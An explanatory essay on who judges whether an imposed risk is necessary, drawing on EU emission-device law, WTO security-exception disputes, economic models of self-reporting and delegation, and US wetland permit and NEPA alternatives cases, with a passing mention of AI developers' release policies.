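# Letting those who impose a risk judge whether it is necessary

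## What a necessity test asks and who answers it

Many laws forbid a harmful activity but permit it where necessary. For example, European Union law bans software that weakens a car's emission controls, but makes an exception where "the need for the device is justified" to protect the engine against damage and keep the car safe to drive. The carmaker is the first to judge whether its engine needs that protection, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no part in the judgment.

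A risk imposer is a party whose activity exposes other people to possible harm. Self-certification of necessity is when the risk imposer decides that the harm is necessary, and either its finding takes effect without prior approval or an authority accepts it without real examination. The practice occurs in medicine, animal research, trade policy and emergency powers, and more recently in the policies AI companies use to decide whether to train or release a powerful model.

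A necessity test is a rule that permits a risk only if it serves an accepted purpose that no less risky means would achieve. Spelled out, it has four questions:

1. Is the purpose one that the rule accepts?
2. Does the activity actually serve that purpose?
3. Is there a less risky alternative, meaning another way to reach the same purpose, available at the time, that exposes others to less harm?
4. Is the risk no larger than the purpose requires?

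A claim of necessity has to pass all of them. Serving a good purpose makes an activity useful but not necessary, though it is easy to stop after question 2 because the activity feels necessary to the people doing it. Question 3 is the hardest, and judges can apply it strictly. In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union read "need" in the carmakers' exception to mean that no other technical solution would avoid the danger. Question 4 concerns the amount of risk rather than the method. Even if a hospital has no substitute for an X-ray in finding a fracture, it may have no reason to use twice the dose it needs.

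Whoever wrote the list of accepted purposes has already decided, at least roughly, whether the purpose is worth the harm, so the necessity test does not cover that question.

### Necessity and safety

Necessity is a separate question from safety, though people often confuse the two. A dentist who X-rays a healthy patient at every visit may be right that each exposure is tiny, but the exposure is needless if the picture would never change the treatment. A surgeon who opens the chest of a patient who would otherwise die within hours imposes an enormous risk that may be entirely necessary.

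Safety and necessity also require different evidence. A risk imposer can show that an activity is safe by estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, but to show that the activity is necessary, it has to investigate alternatives, such as other designs, smaller quantities, or waiting a year. Even a long safety file may not cover these alternatives, so a regulator who treats a low risk estimate as proof of necessity has skipped question 3, however good the estimate is. The opposite mistake is to treat an urgent need as a sign that the activity must be safe enough.

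### Who decides

Rules differ widely in who answers the four questions. The most permissive arrangement is unreviewable self-judgment, in which the risk imposer decides and no court or regulator may ask whether it decided correctly. More often, the risk imposer decides and acts, but a regulator, auditor or court can review the claim of necessity after the activity has begun. For example, a doctor orders a scan on her own judgment, and an insurer may dispute the bill months later.

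Other rules call for prior review, in which someone else examines the claim of necessity before the activity starts. The reviewer may be a colleague of the applicant. Universities, for example, commonly send proposals for animal experiments to an internal committee, whose members share an employer with the applicant. A public authority is more independent, and a legislator can increase that independence by leaving the decision to outside experts with no stake in the activity.

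The formal arrangement can mislead about who decides. An authority that signs every application it receives is not using its power of prior review, so in practice the applicants certify themselves. Lawyers call it deference when a regulator or court accepts another party's judgment instead of making its own. Deference comes in degrees and is not always a failure.

Legislators have decent reasons for letting those who impose a risk judge whether it is necessary. The engineer who built an engine knows what happens inside it on a freezing morning, which a ministry official mostly does not. Some harms occur before any authority could rule on how to respond. Outside review also costs money, and doctors order far more tests than any public body could approve one by one. Doctors, scientists and governments all resist outsiders who second-guess them, and legislators often agree that making such judgments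 is what professions are for.

But these reasons do not all support the same amount of deference. Speed and cost count against prior review, but not much against checking a sample of cases afterwards. Superior knowledge is a reason to make the risk imposer explain itself rather than to take its word, because an engineer can usually show a reviewer the test results. The party with the most knowledge is also usually the one that gains if the risk is judged necessary. Autonomy is the only one of the four reasons that clearly supports leaving the decision alone, and it is weakest where the harm falls on people outside the professional relationship.

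### Burden of proof and standard of review

Even where a reviewer exists, two further rules determine how much the review is worth.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if necessity is neither shown nor disproved. It matters more here than in most disputes because question 3 requires something close to proof of a negative. Suppose nobody knows whether a cleaner method would work. If the risk imposer bears the burden, it must find out before it can rely on the exception. If the objectors bear it, the activity continues while they try to prove that the cleaner method works, usually without access to the factory or the data.

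The standard of review is how closely the reviewer examines the risk imposer's judgment. A court might decide for itself whether the risk is necessary. It might instead ask only whether a reasonable person could have reached the risk imposer's conclusion, or only whether the risk imposer honestly believed it. The same claim can fail under the strictest standard and pass easily under the loosest. A heavy burden of proof also offers little protection if the risk imposer has to prove only that it was sincere.

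### The security exception in trade law

Governments have fought over these same points in trade law, where the dispute is about three words. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) dates from 1947 and is now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It limits what members may do to each other's trade and lists exceptions. The harm here is lost business rather than injury or pollution, but the drafting problem is the same.

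Article XX of the treaty, as printed in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, excuses measures "necessary to protect" such things as public morals and human, animal or plant life. If another member objects, a WTO panel, a tribunal appointed for the dispute, decides whether the measure is necessary. Article XXI, the security exception, instead allows a state to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fall under one of three headings: nuclear materials, arms traffic and military supplies, or action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

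A WTO panel first addressed at length who "it" is, and how much "it" gets to consider, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had barred Ukrainian road and rail cargo bound for Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic from crossing the Ukraine–Russia border directly. The cargo had to go through Belarus, and Russia banned some goods from transit altogether unless it gave special permission. Ukraine complained, and Russia argued that the panel could not examine the matter further once Russia had invoked Article XXI.

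The panel saw three possible readings of "which it considers". The narrowest would let the state judge only whether its action was necessary. The second would also let it define its essential security interests. The widest would let it judge everything, including whether there was a war or emergency.

The panel rejected the widest reading, under which the state alone judges whether the three headings apply. It reasoned that the headings are there to limit the state's discretion, which they would hardly do on that reading. War and international emergency are also facts that an outsider can check. And a treaty duty would do little to bind a member that could end it by declaring that it had lapsed.

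The panel found support in the drafting history, drawing on Kenneth Vandevelde's study of the American delegation's internal papers. In 1947 the delegates were working on the charter of a planned trade organization, and the GATT exception comes from that charter. One draft covered any action that a member might consider "to be necessary and to relate to" the listed subjects, which would have let the member judge both whether the action was necessary and whether it related to those subjects. Another kept the older phrase "relating to", so that the member judged only necessity. Some delegates wanted the freedom that the first draft gave. Others feared that some countries would abuse it, and one thought it better to abandon the charter than to include such a broad exception. The delegation voted for the second draft.

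The panel gave Russia wide latitude on everything else. A state may generally define its own essential security interests if it does so in good faith. It must describe them well enough to show that they are genuine, and in more detail the further the emergency is from armed conflict. Its measures must also plausibly protect those interests. The panel held that once these conditions were met, Russia could decide for itself whether its measures were necessary.

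The panel lightly reviewed two of the four questions, the purpose of the measures and whether they served it, and did not review the other two. It described necessity as the absence of any reasonably available alternative that would break the trade rules less, but it did not ask whether Russia had such an alternative.

Russia also did not have to explain much to win. It described the emergency indirectly, through a "hypothetical question" to the panel about unrest near a border, refugees and sanctions, and said it had information it could not disclose. The panel called Russia's account of its interests "minimally satisfactory". That was enough because the United Nations General Assembly had already recognized that the situation involved armed conflict; a state whose emergency was less well known would have had to explain more.

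Governments in the case proposed both stricter and looser standards. Ukraine wanted the panel to ask whether Russia "could reasonably arrive at the conclusion" that its measures were necessary, which would probably have forced some discussion of alternatives. Australia, a third party in the case, wanted panels to check whether the state truly believed its measures were necessary, judging by its statements and conduct. Singapore thought that even a more intrusive review should go no further than whether the state had acted capriciously. The United States argued that a panel had nothing to decide, because no legal criteria exist for judging what a state considers necessary for its own security.

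WTO panels soon tested the American position in disputes over extra duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, which the United States defended as security measures. In *United States – Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products* (2022), the panel hearing China's complaint held that Article XXI did not justify the duties because it was not persuaded that the United States had acted in time of war or other emergency in international relations. The ruling did not rest on a finding that the duties were unnecessary. Panels reached the same result that day on complaints from Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. Later that month, as *United States–Origin Marking Requirement* recounts, the United States lost another case because it did not convince the panel that events in Hong Kong amounted to an international emergency.

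The American argument is better than these defeats might suggest. In the case Norway brought, the *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2021) of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) pointed out that "it" is the member and "considers" is a verb of belief. The French and Spanish texts use "estimera" and "estime", forms that fit a belief better than an assertion of fact. To the objection that this reading makes the three headings pointless, the USTR replied that a state relying on the emergency heading must consider both that its action is necessary and that it is acting in time of war or emergency. That is a coherent reading of the grammar, and the Congressional Research Service, in *The "National Security Exception" and the World Trade Organization*, accepts that the text does not clearly settle whether panels must defer completely. But under this reading, only the state can enforce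 the limit on its own conduct.

The history also supports both sides. When the panels reported, the USTR (2022) declared that for over 70 years the United States had held that WTO dispute settlement cannot review issues of national security. The American delegation's vote in 1947 is hard to reconcile with that claim. But an American delegate told the 1947 conference that nobody could claim that an action under the exception violated the charter, though a country harmed by it could still seek redress.

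According to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), the United States maintained throughout the steel dispute that the clause was self-judging, but in its closing statements it also argued that there really was an emergency. The complaining countries objected to how late the United States raised this argument.

The United States then appealed, but the WTO's appeal body had lacked the members to hear any case for about three years. The law firm Wiley concluded in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* that the appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely and spared the United States from having to remove or adjust the duties. The USTR had already said it did not intend to remove them.

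## Why a party that profits from a risk will call it necessary too often

A party that collects the gain from a risk while others suffer most of the harm has a reason to run risks that society as a whole would refuse. For example, a government that blocks a neighbour's cargo bears little of the resulting loss, because most of it falls on foreign traders, and a carmaker breathes little of the exhaust from its cars. A small model shows how strong this incentive can be and how large a penalty would be needed to offset it.

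### The incentive

Let B be the benefit that a risk imposer gets from an activity. The activity causes harm of size H with probability p, so the expected harm is pH. The risk imposer bears only a share s of that harm, through lawsuits, injuries to its own staff or lost reputation. The activity is therefore worth B − spH to the risk imposer and B − pH to society, which includes the risk imposer.

Suppose a factory can make a product by either of two processes, and a rule permits the risky one only where it is necessary for making the product. The factory bears a tenth of any harm (s = 0.1). These numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars.

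| Process | Benefit B | Expected harm pH | Worth to the factory | Worth to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10 | 20 | 8 | −10 |
| Safer | 4 | 1 | 3.9 | 3 |

The risky process is unnecessary because the safer one makes the same product. The risky process's extra 6 in benefit is only money saved. But if the factory falsely claims that the safer process would not work, it gains 4.1 and society loses 13.

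The factory's errors all favor the risky process. That process adds 19 to the expected harm, of which the factory bears 1.9. The factory therefore prefers the risky process whenever it saves more than 1.9, while society would want it to save more than 19. If the savings fall between those figures, the factory has a reason to call the risky process necessary when it is not. With savings of 6, the factory would choose the safer process on its own only if it bore more than 6/19 of the harm, or about 32%.

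This result depends on the factory keeping the whole benefit. A vaccine maker whose product also protects people who never pay for it may be too cautious, because it ignores much of the good it does.

### Audits and penalties

Suppose a regulator audits a fraction q of all claims and fines the factory an amount F if an audit finds that its claim is false. A factory that cares only about its average profit will still make the false claim unless qF exceeds 4.1, the amount it gains by cheating. If the regulator audits 5% of claims, the fine has to exceed 82, which is 20 times that gain.

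The factory may be unable to pay a fine of 82. A regulator cannot collect more than a firm owns, so if the factory's assets are worth 50, a fine of 500 deters it no more than a fine of 50. The regulator then has to audit more than 8.2% of claims to deter false ones. This figure assumes that an audit always exposes a false claim, but to expose one the auditor has to find an alternative that the factory wants to hide. If auditors recognize only half of the false claims they examine, the regulator has to audit more than 16.4% of claims.

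Limited assets matter even more when the harm is rare and enormous. Suppose the expected harm of 20 comes from a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that costs 20,000. The factory's tenth would be 2,000, but it can lose only 50, so its expected loss is 0.05 instead of 2. If the safer process has the same chance of a disaster that costs 1,000, the factory's tenth would be 100, still more than it can lose, so its expected loss is also 0.05. The factory then has no financial reason to care which disaster it risks. Its gain from a false claim rises to 6, and the regulator has to audit more than 12% of claims even if its auditors never miss anything.

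Regulators can save on audits by giving lower penalties to parties that admit what they did. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to a model in which an authority catches harmful acts only some of the time. They found that self-reporting helps because the authority doesn't have to spend money detecting people who report themselves, and because those people face a certain penalty instead of a gamble.

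This can work in the factory example if the factory can afford the fine. With a 5% audit rate and a fine of 100, the expected fine is 5. If the regulator charges only 4.9 to a factory that admits using the risky process without needing it, the factory does better to confess than to wait for an audit. But confessing leaves it with 3.1, while the safer process is worth 3.9, so the factory does best to use the safer process.

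A factory's claim that a risk is necessary is less believable than its admission of a violation. The factory is penalized for the admission, and makes it only because an audit might otherwise catch the violation. Claiming necessity brings permission and no penalty, so the regulator learns little from these claims if nobody audits them.

### Why the regulator cannot simply ask

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal everything if both sides want the same outcome, and nothing useful if their interests are exactly opposed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) shows that between these extremes, the better-informed party in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. The ranges can be more informative when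 the two sides' preferences are closer.

Suppose a factory has to release some amount of a pollutant and only the factory knows how much. The regulator considers every amount from 0 to 100 tonnes equally likely. It wants to permit exactly what the process needs, and its loss grows with the square of its error. The factory wants 10 tonnes more than it needs, because that saves money. If the regulator believed exact figures, a factory that needed 40 tonnes would report 50. If the regulator learned to subtract 10, the factory would report 60, and exact figures would soon be useless.

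The factory can report honestly if it reports less precisely. Suppose it says only whether it needs more or less than 30 tonnes, and the regulator permits the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65 tonnes. A factory that needs exactly 30 tonnes would like 40, which is 25 away from both permits, so it has no preference between them. A factory that needs less prefers 15 and one that needs more prefers 65, so both tell the truth. A factory that wants 10 extra tonnes can credibly distinguish at most two ranges. If it wanted only 1 extra tonne, it could distinguish seven, and if it wanted 25 or more, nothing it said would help the regulator.

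Many necessity claims are a yes or no. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, modelled an adviser who is biased towards accepting a project and a decision-maker who knows nothing about it herself. If the bias is small, she should follow his advice, which has the same result as letting him decide. If the bias is large and she would have refused without advice, she should refuse regardless of what he recommends. But if she would have accepted without advice, she should follow his recommendation however biased he is, because an adviser who wants acceptance and still recommends refusal must have seen something bad.

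The regulator's starting presumption therefore matters, as well as the applicant's bias. Suppose that 20 factories in 100 truly have no safer process. If those 20 and 8 of the others claim necessity, 71% of the claims are true. If all 100 claim it, only 20% of the claims are true, and the regulator has learned nothing from them. A sceptical regulator would then refuse them all, including the 20 truthful ones, so honest applicants also have a reason to want claims checked.

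Evidence that the regulator can verify is more useful. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie. The regulator can then treat a missing test result as bad news, since a factory with a good result would have shown it. This works less well for judging alternatives, because a factory that never tested other processes has no results to withhold.

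### How much discretion to allow

Instead of asking the factory what it needs, the regulator could let it decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that letting a better-informed party decide works better than asking for its advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the pollution example, the factory always releases 10 tonnes too many if it decides for itself, but the regulator can be wrong by as much as 35 tonnes if it relies on the factory's vague statement.

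The regulator can also let the factory choose any amount up to a ceiling. The table gives the average squared error under each arrangement, so lower numbers are better.

| Extra tonnes the factory wants | Regulator asks, then decides | Factory decides freely | Factory decides below the best ceiling | Best ceiling (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 159 | 25 | 23 | 95 |
| 10 | 308 | 100 | 87 | 90 |
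| 30 | 833 | 900 | 540 | 70 |
| 50 | 833 | 2,500 | 833 | 50 |

When the factory wants 30 extra tonnes, letting it decide freely is worse than giving every factory a flat permit for 50 tonnes. When it wants 50 extra tonnes, the best ceiling is 50 tonnes and every factory releases exactly that much, so letting factories decide has no benefit.

The ceiling falls as the factory's interests move away from the regulator's. Economists call this the ally principle, meaning that you should give people more discretion when their preferences are closer to yours. Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, trace it to Bengt Holmström. The principle is a good default, but they also note an exception, found by Alonso and Matouschek. When the best rule has gaps in the permitted range, a closer ally may deserve less freedom.

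Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually leaves a decision-maker worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is a reason against having a regulator approve every claim in advance. But a factory that bears a tenth of the harm it causes may well be an extreme case. The regulator may also have some information of its own, and Garfagnini and colleagues found that a decision-maker in that position does better to hear the adviser and keep the decision.

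Armstrong and Vickers's own model comes closest to the question of alternatives. Their regulator can examine the project a firm proposes but cannot see what else the firm could have done. They had mergers in mind, so suppose a firm could make either of two mergers (the numbers are again invented). One would earn the firm 10 and cost consumers 3, for a total of 7. The other would earn the firm 5 and give consumers 4, for a total of 9. If the regulator permits any merger with a positive total, the firm picks the first. If the regulator forbids mergers that hurt consumers, the firm has to pick the second, and society ends up 2 better off than under the first rule.

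Under the stricter rule, the regulator blocks the first merger, worth 7, even if it was the only one available. Armstrong and Vickers show that the best rule in this setting forbids some good projects to push firms towards better ones. Their result changes when firms must work to discover projects, because the regulator may then do better by permitting some slightly harmful ones to reward the search. A strict necessity rule can therefore stop firms from hiding safer options they already have, but it may also discourage them from looking for new projects.

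### Sincere mistakes

Unlike the factory's managers in the model, real managers may not know that the safer process would work, or may have persuaded themselves that it wouldn't. Motivated reasoning is the habit of examining unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, which leads people to sincerely reach the conclusion they wanted. James Madison distinguished this bias from dishonesty when he wrote that a man's interest in his own case "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity" (quoted in Vermeule 2012, *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*).

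The search for alternatives leaves a lot of room for bias because it has no natural stopping point. An engineer who hopes to keep the risky process may give up on the safer one after a single bad trial. If the risky process had failed its first trial, she might have adjusted the settings and run three more. She has not lied, and every line of her report may be accurate.

Penalties should deter her employer less, since people do not expect to be fined for saying what they believe is true. Suppose the factory thinks an auditor would have only a 1-in-10 chance of disagreeing with it. At a 5% audit rate, the fine now has to exceed 820 rather than 82. If the factory is certain that it is right, no fine will deter it. Heavy fines could still help if they make managers check their beliefs before filing a claim, but this effect is weaker than the one in the simple model.

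This arithmetic does not show how many false claims are sincere, and an outsider often cannot tell in a particular case either. But every sincere one would pass the review Australia proposed for trade disputes, which examines whether a party honestly believes its claim.

### The case for judging one's own case

Lawyers have an old maxim against this, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, or "no one should be judge in his own case". It appears in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code. In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke applied it to a college of physicians that claimed the power to fine and imprison unlicensed doctors and kept part of the fines.

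Vermeule calls the maxim a "misleading half-truth". He points out that someone has to have the last word, and whoever has it will be judging the limits of their own power. Taking a decision away from one biased party may only give it to another, such as a regulator. Voters blame a regulator for accidents but seldom thank it for useful products, so it may count harms in full and benefits at, say, a fifth of their value. Such a regulator would refuse an activity with a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 5, although society would gain 5 from it.

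Vermeule argues that even where an impartial judge exists, people have to weigh impartiality against other things they want, such as low cost. In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, for example, players call their own lines because referees for every match would be too expensive. The players have some reason to be fair, since an opponent can retaliate, but Vermeule adds that self-serving calls increase as the match nears its end.

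Another argument for letting interested parties judge is their expertise, since people with a stake in a decision have the most reason to learn the facts. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court let a state medical board investigate doctors and then rule on the charges it had brought, partly because banning such arrangements would have upset too many procedures that worked well.

Vermeule's third consideration is independence. Although Madison thought it indecent for Congress to set its own pay, the framers of the US Constitution allowed it because they feared that state governments would control any legislators they paid. Vermeule also argues that self-interest can make officials more active, which is useful when society wants them to act.

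His examples are public officials, and not all of his arguments apply equally well to a factory. The arguments from cost and expertise plainly do. So does the argument from activity, which resembles Armstrong and Vickers's point about rewarding firms for searching. The argument from independence mostly does not, since a constitution protects legislators from outside control for reasons that have nothing to do with factories. Legislators who set their own pay also do it in public and face elections, and one delegate, Roger Sherman, expected them to pay themselves too little. A factory's neighbours usually cannot see its test results or vote out its managers.

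The most useful advice in Vermeule's argument for necessity rules is to look for other protections before giving the decision to someone else. The framers let each house of Congress expel its own members but required a two-thirds vote, so that a bare majority could not purge its opponents. A regulator could similarly let the factory judge necessity but make it post a bond or buy insurance, so that it has more than 50 to lose.

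### When deference is the better choice

A regulator that reviews claims will catch some false ones, but it will also spend money and refuse some true ones by mistake. In the first example, accepting a false claim cost society 13. Suppose a true claim is worth 5 to society, each review costs 1, and reviewers catch 80% of false claims but wrongly refuse 10% of true ones.

If half of 100 claims are false, reviewing them all prevents losses of 520 and costs 125, including the cost of refusing true claims. If only 5 are false, review prevents losses of 52 and costs 147.5, so the regulator should defer to the applicants. The losses prevented equal the cost of review when about 14% of claims are false. If each false claim did ten times the damage, the break-even share would be about 1.4%, so a regulator needs far more confidence in its applicants before it defers to them on severe harms.

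Deference makes the most sense where the party imposing the risk shares heavily in the harm, as a pilot does aboard her own aircraft. It also makes sense where mistakes do little damage, or where the reviewer knows so little that it would reject many true claims of necessity. The model supports deference much less where a firm keeps the profit, strangers bear the harm and a disaster would cost more than the firm owns.

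Checks may be what keeps the rate of false claims low, so a low rate is not by itself a reason to stop checking. If the regulator finds that only 5% of claims are false and dismisses its auditors, the factory can again gain 4.1 by lying and lose nothing. The regulator can instead audit only some of the claims. Auditing 9 claims in 100 costs 9 instead of 100, and it is enough to deter the deliberate false claims in the first example if the auditors miss nothing and each factory has 50 to lose.

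## How the stated purpose decides whether a safer alternative exists

The factory in the earlier example had to lie to keep its risky process, because the safer process made the same product. It could have avoided the lie by saying that its purpose was to make the product at the lowest possible cost, not just to make it. The safer process would then not be an alternative, and an auditor who checked every test result would find nothing false.

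Each detail an applicant adds to the stated purpose can rule out alternatives. Suppose a developer wants to build on a marsh, one of 40 plots for sale in the county.

| Stated purpose | Plots that would serve it |
|---|---|
| Build housing | 40 |
| Build 300 homes | 12 |
| Build 300 homes on the waterfront | 5 |
| Build 300 homes with a marina | 2 |
| Build 300 homes with a marina on this marsh | 1 |

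The land is the same in every row. An AI developer can similarly narrow its purpose, from helping to cure a disease to releasing a particular model this year.

### The wetland permit test

American regulators have dealt with this problem for decades when deciding who may fill in a wetland. Section 404 of the Clean Water Act requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to put dredged or fill material into the waters of the United States, which include many wetlands. The Corps applies guidelines issued by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

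Under the current guidelines (eCFR, *Restrictions on discharge*), the Corps may not permit a discharge if a practicable alternative would do less harm to the aquatic ecosystem, unless that alternative has other serious environmental drawbacks. This rule closely resembles question 3 of the necessity test. An alternative is practicable if it is available and feasible given cost, technology and logistics "in light of overall project purposes". Land the applicant does not own counts if the applicant could reasonably obtain it.

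The Corps works with two versions of the purpose. The basic purpose is the plain function of the thing, such as shelter in the case of housing. The overall purpose is narrower and reflects what this applicant wants, such as a large housing development within reach of a particular city. The review then goes roughly like this:

1. The Corps uses the basic purpose to decide whether the project is "water dependent", meaning that it has to be in or near a wetland or other special aquatic site. A marina is water dependent and a restaurant is not.
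2. If the project is not water dependent, the Corps presumes that practicable alternatives exist outside such sites and would do less harm. The applicant has to clearly demonstrate otherwise.
3. The applicant compares other sites and designs. EPA guidance requires this in every case, even for a marina.
4. The Corps judges the alternatives against the overall purpose. If none is practicable, the applicant must still take practicable steps to reduce the harm, and the Corps must refuse any discharge that would significantly degrade the waters.

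The applicant must prove that no safer alternative exists. But an applicant that controls the wording of the purpose can do this easily, by defining the purpose so that only the plot it already owns can meet it.

### A resort in the marsh

This nearly happened on Grand Isle, Louisiana, in the late 1980s, when Plantation Landing Resort wanted to fill 22 acres of tidal marsh and 37 acres of shallow bay bottom. It planned a marina with 339 condominiums, 398 townhouses, a motel, a restaurant, a bar and shops, and described the project as one fully integrated waterfront complex.

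The EPA suggested other sites and layouts. The Corps's New Orleans district forwarded them to the applicant and accepted the applicant's objection that they would produce a "disarticulated project". The district wrote in its own assessment that there appeared to be other sites for each part of the resort, but it classed the whole project as water dependent, including the convenience store. It also treated the applicant as the authority on what was practicable, so the applicant was in effect certifying itself even though the Corps had the power of prior review.

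In *Permit Elevation, Plantation Landing Resort, Inc* (1989), U.S. Army Corps of Engineers headquarters rejected this approach and held that the Corps must define the purpose itself. Nothing in the record explained why the parts of the resort had to be together, except that the applicant had proposed them that way. If that were enough, almost any business could count as water dependent by putting "waterfront" in front of its name.

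Headquarters told the district to reevaluate the project one component at a time and to presume that the homes and the restaurant could go on dry land, away from the marina. The applicant could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, for example that the homes would not be economically viable anywhere else.

The district had also argued that the resort would take only 0.005% of the salt marsh in coastal Louisiana. Headquarters answered that many small losses add up. Even if correct, the figure would have shown only the size of the harm, not that the harm was necessary.

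### How often the Corps says no

Schutz (2005) refers to the alternatives requirement in the title *The Steepest Hurdle in Obtaining A Clean Water Act Section 404 Permit*, yet the Corps rarely denies a permit. Seven EPA reports to Congress cover 1,135 individual permit applications announced in May through September and November 2014 (EPA, 2015) and in July 2015 (EPA, 2016). At the time of reporting, the Corps had issued 147 permits and denied one. Applicants had withdrawn 60 applications, and 916 were still pending.

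Denials were therefore about 0.5% of the 208 applications that had ended in a permit, a denial or a withdrawal. PEER, an advocacy group for public employees who work on the environment, also calls the Corps's denial rate minuscule and counts it among several trends it considers disturbing.

The low denial rate may well be disturbing, but it doesn't show that the Corps accepts whatever applicants tell it. Some applicants withdraw because an official warned them that they would be denied, and others because their financing fell through. If every withdrawal was effectively a denial, the Corps turned away 29% of these applicants rather than 0.5%. The pending cases could also change the rate, since the most disputed applications probably take the longest.

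A count of denials also misses projects that applicants alter to get a permit. *Practicable Alternatives for Wetlands Development Under the Clean Water Act* describes a homebuilder who persuaded the authorities that no other site was practicable but agreed to change her design. Her case would count as a permit issued. Other developers can shrink a project until it qualifies for a nationwide permit, a standing authorization for activities with minimal effects. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026) presents these permits as an incentive to reduce damage.

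Developers who read the rule and buy dry land instead don't appear in permit records. The Environmental Working Group, another advocacy organization, studied seven years of Corps records that it had requested in 1994 and found six counties where probably nobody had ever applied for a wetland permit. Perhaps nobody there wanted to build on a wetland, or the rule deterred those who did, or they filled wetlands without applying.

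A denial rate near zero could reflect a reviewer who approves everything or a strict reviewer whose decisions everyone can predict. It would be more informative to compare each project as the developer first proposed it with the version the Corps permitted, and count the acres of wetland saved, though this would still miss the developers who never applied.

### Toledo and Marion

Courts have disagreed about how much weight an applicant's own goals should get, mainly in cases under a different law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). NEPA requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects that they build, fund or approve. The agency must compare reasonable alternatives in an environmental impact statement, but it may then choose a harmful one. The Corps usually relies on the same study of alternatives for its section 404 decision.

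In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), residents near the airport in Toledo, Ohio, challenged its expansion into a hub for the cargo airline Burlington Air Express. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that local and state authorities had attracted the airline from Fort Wayne, Indiana, by promising a $30 million sorting facility and $28 million of other improvements. Residents worried about the noise of 44 takeoffs and landings a night. The airline had investigated 17 sites in four states, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest of the case, *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991). But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied in depth only the options of approving the Toledo plan and doing nothing.

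The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld that choice. Judge Clarence Thomas wrote that an agency should consider the applicant's needs and goals when it sets its objectives, and that courts should accept those objectives if they are reasonable. Congress had told the FAA to encourage cargo hubs but not to decide where the country's airports should go. Thomas warned that an agency may not define its objectives so narrowly that only one alternative meets them. But he accepted the goal of launching a cargo hub in Toledo to help Toledo's economy, a goal that a hub in Fort Wayne could hardly meet.

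*Defining the Scope of Alternatives in an EIS After Citizens Against Burlington* (Kirsch and Rippy, 1991) points out that the FAA had never stated this goal. Its impact statement mentioned economic growth only as a benefit of the project. Judge James Buckley, who dissented in part, complained that the FAA had accepted the airline's "Toledo-or-bust" position without testing it.

Six years later the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, took the opposite view in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997). The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam Sugar Creek to make a reservoir for itself and a rural water district with 15,000 customers. The Corps considered only sources that could supply both. The court held that the general goal was to supply water to two users, and that the Corps had never examined whether they needed a single source. For instance, Marion might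 have connected its treatment plant to an existing pipeline from another lake, seven miles away.

The Corps argued that it had to accept Marion's definition because Marion was going to build the project. The court rejected this argument, openly disagreed with Thomas and quoted Buckley's dissent. It ordered the lower court to cancel the permit, although it thought a single reservoir was possibly, "even probably," the best answer.

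The Seventh Circuit's approach would probably have required the FAA to study Fort Wayne, because the general goal was a cargo hub for the airline. It is better for a necessity test, since Thomas's approach lets the applicant's choice of site become part of the purpose. But it delayed Marion's new water supply, which the city still lacked eight years after its first proposal.

### What the Supreme Court changed in 2025

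Challenges like the one in Marion are now harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The D.C. Circuit had cancelled the railway's approval because the 3,600-page impact statement did not fully analyze the extra drilling and refining the line might cause. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the agency did not have to study the effects of those separate projects.

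The Court's reasoning also applies to alternatives, although the outcome of the case did not depend on how an agency defines a project's purpose. Judges must defer substantially to agencies on which alternatives are feasible, as long as the agencies' choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". A court need not cancel an approval because of a defective impact statement unless there is reason to think that the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study. Marion's opponents would have found that hard to show, since the Corps had already approved the dam twice.

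The Court deferred in this way because NEPA only prescribes a procedure, and it named the Clean Water Act among the laws that do restrict what an agency may approve. The ban on filling a wetland when a practicable alternative exists therefore still applies. Weaker review under NEPA could still affect the ban indirectly, because the Corps usually takes its information about alternatives from the NEPA study. If that study isn't detailed enough, the guidelines require the Corps to supplement it.

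### Should a regulator redesign a private project?

Applicants reply that regulators should not redesign private projects. A developer knows what its customers will buy and loses money if it is wrong, while a Corps official does neither. A regulator free to restate the purpose could also deem every project unnecessary, since someone else can always build homes elsewhere.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers accepted part of this argument in a case about a landowner who wanted to clear a wetland to grow soybeans. Opponents wanted the Corps to view the purpose from the public's side, and the country could have got enough soybeans from other farms. The court did not require this. The Corps explained in the Plantation Landing decision that an alternative has to be available to the applicant, and soybeans grown by other people were not. Dry farmland that the applicant could afford to buy or rent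 would have met that requirement.

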